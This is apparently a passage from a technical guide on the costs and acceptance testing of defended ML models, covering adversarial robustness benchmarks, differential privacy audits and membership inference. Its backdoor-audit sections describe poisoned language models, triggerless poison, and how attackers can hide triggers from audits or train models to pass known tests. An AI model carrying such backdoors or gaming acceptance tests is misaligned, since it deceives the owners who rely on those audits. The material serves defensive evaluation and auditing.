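*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from RobustBench with that of undefended ("vanilla") models. The undefended models include the best published model, the median published model and a model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture |
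|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, r = 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, r = 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, r = 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞, r = 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which some of its chart captions contradict. For example, according to one caption, every defended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy below 64%.

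The gap to the best undefended model is the accuracy that an owner free to use any classifier would give up. But this gap overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best undefended models often also have better architectures. On ImageNet the best model scores 91.0% and the median 82.6%, so measuring from the median instead makes the gap 8.4 points smaller.

Matching the architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate because nobody had published an undefended accuracy for the exact architecture. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, based on ten models, and the gap on CIFAR-10 rises slightly to 7.92 points. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 models also used extra training data, which the undefended models they were matched with probably didn't, so the loss with equal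 data may be larger.

The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average. On CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, the top ten have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best undefended model. On CIFAR-100, the top ten are still 21.21 points below the best undefended model.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some kinds of data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In the paper's example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are mostly noise. There might be 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. One of them alone is almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign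 matches the class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by r = 0.06 shifts that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature barely changes, but a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate on clean data.

On some inputs, the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. These make up about 5% of inputs without an attack, when the weak features are right, and about 95% under attack, when the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so for every 1% of clean inputs it gets wrong by trusting the strong feature, it can get at most 95/5 = 19% of attacked inputs right. Even with unlimited training data, a clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

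Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that standard image datasets aren't like Tsipras and colleagues' example. They measured the L∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The closest pair was 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. If all possible images of different classes are more than 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change of up to r. It picks the class of the nearest possible image, which is always the correct class because the changed image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. The data in Tsipras and colleagues' example doesn't meet this condition, because the noise makes the classes overlap.

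The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier, which would require information about every image that could belong to each class. Distances between existing images also don't show what lies between them, such as the altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid.

Yang and colleagues blame the loss mainly on poor generalisation. Under attack, their adversarially trained network classified about 93% of training images correctly but only 43.51% of test images. They then added dropout to TRADES (β = 6), switching off random parts of the network during training. Robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 84.5%, still 9 points below that of their undefended network.

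Too little training data could explain this poor generalisation. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two overlapping classes with d features, where a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as

r² × √d,

whatever the training algorithm. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, though the formula leaves out unknown constants and so can't predict how many images a real network needs. Images that are almost purely black and white, like MNIST digits, are an exception. A classifier can round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes, and then needs no more data than usual.

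On RobustBench, extra photographs made the same network both more accurate and more robust, which supports this explanation. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, showed that the extra data doesn't need labels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between a robust model and a standard one.

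For small photographs at r = 8/255, the evidence suggests that much of the lost accuracy is due to limited data and imperfect training methods. This is little help to a model's owner today, because no defended model in *VanillaBench* is as accurate as the best undefended one.

### Why privacy costs accuracy on rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model has to memorise some training labels to reach the best possible accuracy. He defines the memorisation of an example as

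Pr[right label when trained with the example] − Pr[right label when trained without it].

Suppose a set of 50,000 photographs contains one kingfisher. Memorising its label is worthwhile if about 1 in 50,000 future photographs will show a kingfisher, but useless if nothing like it will appear again. The trainer can't tell which is true from one example, so a model that gets the useful cases right must memorise the useless ones too.

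Feldman calculates how much accuracy a model loses by not memorising examples when there are 50,000 kinds of image and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 images, about 17% are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error rate. With ten equally common classes, a model that memorises nothing still guesses a tenth of these labels correctly, so its error rate rises by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The best possible model has an error rate of about 15%.

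Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. If a model trained without the kingfisher would label it correctly 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 and ignoring δ, a model trained with it will do so at most 27% of the time. At ε = 2 the limit is 74%, so the example policy still permits a lot of memorisation, although a given training method may memorise much less. Feldman cites private models by Papernot and co-authors that scored 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy.

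*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it's unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. Feldman's argument assumes that the model can't work out the label from other data. Pretraining on public photographs of kingfishers would remove the need to memorise the private one.

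### Small groups lose the most

If a model has to memorise rare cases, differential privacy should reduce accuracy most for small groups. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) tested this on MNIST by cutting the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it classified 98% of 2s correctly but only 77% of 8s.

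Overall accuracy can hide this. If 8s were as rare in use as in that training set (0.9%), the 20-point drop would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Clipping causes part of the drop in accuracy on the 8s. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended on their large gradients to learn the digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, while those for common digits were under 3. Clipping every gradient to a maximum length of C = 1 removes most of this difference. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and adding noise lowered it further to 77%.

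The pattern also appeared in more realistic tasks. A private gender classifier, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces, even though the network had been pretrained on public ImageNet data. A private classifier of tweets likewise lost more accuracy on African-American English. Group size isn't the only factor, however. Reptiles were fairly rare in a test on photographs of plants and animals, but the private model still classified them well.

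The usual remedy for low accuracy on a small group is to repeat its examples or give them more weight, but this weakens DP-SGD's guarantee, as duplicated sequences did for VaultGemma. An owner who wants privacy should set a minimum clean accuracy for each important group, and may need to collect more data from small groups or accept a larger ε.

### Where the computing goes

Some defences use most of their extra computing in training, and others use it every time the model makes a prediction. The table gives typical figures for the methods described earlier. A run means passing one input through one network.

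| Method | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, seven-step PGD | 8 gradient computations per update instead of 1 | 1 run |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, 50 models | About as much as one model, since each example trains only one of the 50 | 50 runs |
| Finite Aggregation, 1,600 models | About 32 times as much, since each example trains 32 models | 1,600 runs |
| Randomised smoothing | About as much as ordinary training | Up to 100,000 noisy copies for a certificate |
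| DP-SGD | A separate gradient for every example and very large batches (about 518,000 sequences for VaultGemma) | 1 run |

The last column matters more for a busy service. If an owner trains a model on 50,000 images for 100 passes, seven-step PGD adds 35 million gradient computations. That is equivalent to roughly 105 million runs of the model if a gradient takes three times as much computing as a run. The same computing would produce only about 1,050 smoothing certificates at 100,000 runs each.

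DP-SGD also makes it harder to try different settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's network for classifying plants and animals took 3.5 hours per pass through the data with DP-SGD, compared with about 16 minutes without it, so they could do only one full training run. This 13-fold slowdown may not apply to current systems, because it was measured with 2019 software and batches of just 32 images.

### Cheaper training can weaken a model

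An owner may want to offset the extra data and computing these policies require by using less in the rest of training. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) found in *No Free Efficiency* that this can make a model more vulnerable even when its clean accuracy stays the same. They tested two ways to reduce the data needed. One was to train on a small set of images that a scoring method rated most valuable, instead of a larger set of low-rated ones. The other was to fine-tune a pretrained network on fewer images instead of training a new one on more.

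The table shows results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. "Steps withstood" is the average number of PGD steps at which the network still classified the image correctly. The last column gives the share of training images that a membership inference attack identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Steps withstood | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set, low-rated images | 48.07% | 3.85 | 0.12% |
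| Smaller set, high-rated images | 47.97% | 1.33 | 0.16% |
| From scratch, more images | 67.71% | 3.58 | 0.05% |
| Pretrained, fewer images | 67.88% | 1.00 | 0.21% |

The drop in robustness is large, and it appeared on all three image datasets in the study. The privacy results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker evidence, because random guessing would identify 0.1% of the training images. The difference was clearer on celebrity faces, where one attack identified 1.43% of the high-rated images and 0.32% of the low-rated ones. None of these networks had a defence, and their clean accuracy was low for CIFAR-10, so the results may not carry over to a well-trained defended model.

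Liu and colleagues also compared three language models for mathematics, two of which had skipped the usual fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. All three solved at least 98% of ordinary problems, but on problems altered to mislead them, the two that skipped fine-tuning solved about 82% and the conventional model solved 89.3%. The conventional model leaked more on one privacy test and less on another. The comparison covers whole training procedures, so it doesn't show which shortcut caused the difference.

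Private fine-tuning of a public model remains valid despite these findings, because the differential privacy guarantee for the fine-tuning data doesn't depend on where the starting weights came from. But an owner who switches to a pretrained network to save computing should measure robust accuracy again.

### When the defended model is worth it

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. A defended model with the average results from *VanillaBench* on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255 has 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The matched undefended model has 95.08% clean accuracy, which is 7.59 points higher. If it gets every attacked image wrong, as Yang and colleagues' undefended network did, its robust accuracy is 0%.

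If attackers alter 1,000 of 10,000 images, the undefended model gets about 8,557 right and the defended one about 8,408. If they alter 2,000, the figures are about 7,606 and 8,068. The defended model does better when the share of attacked images exceeds

gap / (gap + c × robust accuracy),

where c is the cost of an error on an attacked image divided by the cost of an ordinary error. With c = 1 this is 7.59 / 61.03, or about 12%. With c = 100 it is about 0.14%, or one image in 700.

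Yang and colleagues observe that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs and rarely adversarial ones. If a successful attack and an ordinary mistake do equal harm, the undefended model would therefore be the better choice for many systems. The defended model makes sense where attacks are common, or where a successful attack, such as one that lets malware into a hospital's network, does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

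A better defended model is worth using at a lower rate of attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model has 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% on adversarial ones. It does better than even the best undefended model, which has 99.50% clean accuracy, once attackers alter about 7% of images. That threshold falls to 0.08% if an error on an altered image counts 100 times as much as one on a clean image (c = 100).

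The calculation assumes that attackers choose images at random and that the attack rate is the same for both models. Attackers may return more often to a model they can fool, which favours the defended one. The robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a stronger attack would raise the threshold. The most important assumption is that every attack stays within r. If attackers crop or blur their images instead, as the phishing gangs did, the defended model may do no better under attack than the undefended one, and the owner would lose 7.59 points of clean accuracy without any benefit.

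## Testing whether the trained model keeps its policy

The people who decide whether to deploy a model usually get its test results from the team that trained it, and those results are often too good. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested 49 models with published defences against adversarial examples. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight.

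### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, a test with fixed settings, so nobody can weaken it by tuning it badly. It consists of four attacks:

- Auto-PGD follows the gradient as PGD does, but adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2r and checks its progress several times over 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the most harmful image it has found.
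- Targeted Auto-PGD runs the same search with a different loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

Targeted Auto-PGD needs its own loss because a network can hide its gradient just by producing large scores. Suppose the top three classes score 10, 6 and 2, and the top one is right. Its probability is about 98%. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no prediction, but the probability is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the ordinary loss to zero. In its simplest form, for a correctly classified image, the replacement loss is

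−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

This is −4/8, or −0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss but 0.00% under the targeted version. Another had 79.28% under FAB, the same as its clean accuracy, but 20.44% under Square Attack. These two attacks and both versions of Auto-PGD succeeded on different images, so together they lowered the second network's accuracy to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% its developers had reported.

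Luck also matters when a model is close to the limit. The example policy requires 60% robust accuracy. A model whose true robust accuracy is just under 60% still has about a 5% chance of scoring 62.5% or more on 1,000 test images. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it has about the same chance of scoring 60.8% or more.

### Signs that the attack failed

A high score may only mean that the attack went wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

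- A one-step attack fools the model more often than a many-step attack.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradients, such as examples made on another network, work better than attacks that do.
- Random changes within r fool the model on images where the gradient attack failed.
- A much larger r doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- Unlimited changes don't reduce accuracy to 0%.

The check with unlimited changes is the easiest to interpret. At r = 255/255 an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so accuracy should fall to zero. If the model still scores 25%, the attack is broken, and its result at r = 8/255 can't be trusted either.

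An attack that stops improving as the number of steps grows may have found the worst input, or it may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few steps in either case, so the tester should try another loss and other step sizes before trusting the result.

A model that shows none of these signs can still have obfuscated gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had started to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient proof that gradients are not obfuscated, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

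### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

Their methods were fairly simple. If a defence rounds each colour value before classifying the image, the gradient becomes zero, so the attacker runs the rounding as usual but computes the gradient as if it weren't there. This works because rounding barely changes the picture. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. When Croce and Hein averaged over 20 draws, the robust accuracy of one randomised network fell from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences from 2018 that didn't depend on hidden gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

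Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines for such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), noting that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences. Developers began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In 2025, researchers repeated the exercise on published defences for language models, with similar results.

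AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, as Croce and Hein recommend. MeanSparse, for example, lost about two more points to an attack designed around it than to AutoAttack. Before accepting a model, the owner should pay people who didn't build it to try to break it, and give them the weights, the code and a description of the defence. For a language model, the owner should also fix the number of attempts in advance, since repeated prompt injections succeed far more often than single ones.

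### Privacy tests that count confident guesses

Tests of membership inference used to report average accuracy, which can greatly overstate or understate the danger of an attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier by comparing each image's loss with a fixed threshold. The attack was right 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be training images. It could confidently recognise only images that had not been in the training set.

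They recommend measuring how many training records an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their own attack, LiRA, takes into account that some images are easier than others:

1. Train many shadow models on random halves of similar data, so that about half of them learn from the image in question.
2. For each shadow model, take the probability p it gives to the right label and compute ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve.
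3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the image and another to the models that didn't.
4. Compute the same value for the target model, and divide the height of the "trained" curve at that point by the height of the "not trained" curve.

Suppose the image is an unusual picture of a boat. Shadow models average 6 if they trained on it and 2 if they didn't, each with a standard deviation of 1. The target model's value is 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. The likelihood ratio is e⁴, or about 55, so the picture was very probably in the training set. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the averages might be 5.2 and 5.0. The same value of 5 then gives a ratio of 0.98, which is almost no evidence, yet a fixed threshold would treat the two pictures alike.

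At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, while the fixed threshold identified 0.0% on both. Their average accuracies on CIFAR-10 were close, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the fixed threshold. LiRA used 256 shadow models, which take about a day to train at six minutes each. A version that needs less compute trains only models that haven't seen the image, and it identified at most a fifth fewer records.

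*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes LiRA as still widely regarded as the best membership inference attack at very low false-positive rates, and finds that its success is closely related to the ratio of test loss to training loss. An owner can track that ratio with little computation between full tests. Neither the ratio nor LiRA's average success rate replaces a test on the most vulnerable records, where Aerni and colleagues found far more leakage than the average suggested.

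### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

A membership inference attack can also refute a claim of differential privacy. Rearranging the limit that the definition sets on such attacks gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

Suppose a supplier claims ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The formula shows that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0, which contradicts the claim if the two rates are accurate.

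To measure the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates, the auditor chooses one record, trains many models with it and many without it, and runs the attack on each. With 1,000 models of each kind, rates of 20% and 1% mean 200 true positives and 10 false positives. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence, the true-positive rate could be as low as 17.6% and the false-positive rate as high as 1.83%. Even then, ε is at least about 2.3, so the claim that ε is 2 is false. With only 100 models of each kind, the limits for the same observed rates would be 12.7% and 5.4%. The lower bound on ε would then be about 0.8, which would not disprove the claim.

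In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this method on a published program that classified MNIST digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21. They mislabeled one digit image, added a checkerboard pattern to its corner, and trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The loss on the image fell below their threshold in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. Allowing for sampling error, ε had to be above 2.79, over ten times the claimed value. They estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one processor.

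The error was that the program divided each example's gradient by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping it to the limit, but calculated the noise as if it had clipped first. One example could therefore contribute up to 4,096 times the amount the noise was calculated for. The program's developers confirmed the error.

This type of mistake is common, and Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier examples. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) later used the same error to test a new auditing method. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tests for noise that is too weak, which can happen when the work is spread over several machines. Such an audit shows that something is wrong but not where, so *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a tool that inspects the software's internals to find the faulty step.

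A low bound doesn't confirm the supplier's claim, because a different record or a better attack might have revealed more. The auditor therefore has to choose the record and the threshold in trial runs and then discard those models. Tramèr and colleagues trained 26,000 models to choose the image they used as their record.

### Auditing in a single training run

Training a model the size of VaultGemma 2,000 times is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one run because it tests many records at once. The auditor prepares a set of test examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses from the model's behaviour whether each canary was included, and may skip the doubtful ones.

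If the training is differentially private, and ignoring δ, the chance of guessing any one coin flip correctly is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

For ε = 2 this is 88%. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should get no more than about 881 right on average, and has less than a 5% chance of getting 900 right. An auditor who does get 900 right can reject the claim of ε = 2 with 95% confidence.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 4, this method gave a lower bound of 1.8. The canaries reduced the network's accuracy by less than 5%. The auditor could see the weights at every training step, which most attackers cannot.

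The gap between 1.8 and 4 leaves room for serious faults, and later methods have narrowed it. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that turning each canary's score into a yes or a no discards information. At each step, they measure how far the noisy update points in the direction of the canary's gradient, and they add up these values over the run. The totals form two bell curves, one for canaries that were in the data and one for those that were not. The bound on ε is calculated from the distance between the curves and their widths. With a proven ε of 8, this method recovered about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for a method from 2024 and 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' method.

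Suppose a fault raises the true ε to 6 while the supplier claims 4. If each method recovers the same share of the true value as it did at 8, Steinke and colleagues' method would give about 2.5 and miss the fault, while Agrawal and colleagues' would give about 5 and detect it. But Agrawal and colleagues' method relies on the totals following bell curves, and the auditor needs the noisy gradient from every step. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) also claims tight bounds from one run, using a different statistical method.

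Some owners hope the true ε is far below the proven one, which would make a weak guarantee safe to accept. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) calls the existing evidence discouraging, since audits come within about 30% of the proven value for many kinds of attacker.

A one-run audit requires the developer to add canaries to the training data before training starts, so a buyer who wants this audit needs to ask for them in the contract.

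### What backdoor audits find and miss

Accuracy on clean data doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor because, as *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) explains, an unknown trigger may never appear in the validation data. Guessing the trigger is also impractical if it is, for example, a random string of eight lowercase letters, which has about 209 billion possibilities.

A tester with access to the training process can plant poison in a copy of the data, using as many examples as the policy allows the attacker, and train a separate model on it. If the process stops all 20 of 20 test poisons, the tester can be 95% confident that it stops at least 86% of poisons of the same kinds. The result doesn't extend to kinds the tester didn't try, and it doesn't show whether the model awaiting acceptance already contains somebody else's backdoor.

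For that, the tester has to examine the model itself. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audit fine-tuned language models for poison that has no trigger word and acts on one type of task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks it for a short verse. The auditor compares the model with its base model on 141 types of task and selects the three on which the two models' next-token predictions differ most. The auditor then collects 90 answers per task from each model and searches for phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

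Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 models they had poisoned. The attack worked in 53 of them, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. The audit identified the right task in 45 of the 53. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model kept writing "make sure" in its summaries of dialogues.

The detection rate is high partly because the audit and the definition of a working attack use the same 60% threshold. The audit identified only 11 of the 55 weaker attacks. An attack that puts a false claim about a company into 40% of answers would count as weak but could do a lot of damage.

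The audit can also miss strong attacks. One model put the word "Birds" into 92% of its verses, but the search discarded the word because the base model sometimes used it as well. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the audit passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. Fine-tuning on many harmless tasks also hid the poison. The audit found the right task in 8 of 12 models with 20 such tasks, but in at most two with 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took over three times as much compute. If the base model has the same poison from pretraining, comparing the two models won't reveal it.

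*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for trigger words without running the model. The method measures how the model's weights differ from those of a trusted reference model, then compares the difference for each token with what clean fine-tuning produces. In many cases, one of the trigger's tokens ranked first among 49,152 tokens. But the researchers attacked their own method and found that an attacker who knows it can hide the trigger during training without weakening the backdoor.

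A positive result from either audit is a good reason to reject a model, but a negative result is weak evidence for accepting it, so a buyer should also ask who supplied the fine-tuning data and the base model.

### An acceptance checklist

The table applies these tests to the example policy for CIFAR-10 and adds two rows for language models. The owner should also check clean accuracy in every case, both overall and for each important group.

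| Policy | Evidence needed to accept | Retrain if |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, with certificates | The tester's own recount of the votes certifies at least 50% of test images against five poisoned images; retraining one of the 50 models from its seed gives the same weights | The certified share is below 50%, or an image's part depends on other images |
| Backdoors in a fine-tuned language model | Known sources for the data and the base model; the training process stops the tester's own poisons; audits find nothing | An audit finds planted content or a trigger, or a test poison survives |
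| Adversarial examples | At least 60.8% robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images, under AutoAttack and an outsider's adaptive attack; none of the five warning signs | Any attack within r brings accuracy below 60% |
| Membership inference | The tester's own calculation of ε from the training records, including tuning runs, gives at most 2; an audit with canaries gives no bound above 2 | An audit gives a bound above 2, or the training included a step that the calculation leaves out |
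| Hostile text | Adaptive attacks succeed no more often than the policy tolerates, over a stated number of attempts; the model still completes ordinary tasks | Attacks succeed too often, or the model refuses or ignores legitimate requests |

Some failures require a better test before any retraining. If the model shows one of the five warning signs, its robust accuracy is still unknown. If five added images change a certified prediction, the program that computes the certificates has a bug, which the owner should fix before recounting.

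A privacy failure is harder to repair. Further training with the right amount of noise doesn't remove the private information that can already be extracted from the weights. The developer has to start again from weights that were never trained on the private data, and withdraw any copies of the faulty model.

After any retraining, the tester should repeat every test in the table, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. The second round needs new triggers, new canaries and a new adaptive attack, because the developer may have trained the model to pass the old tests.
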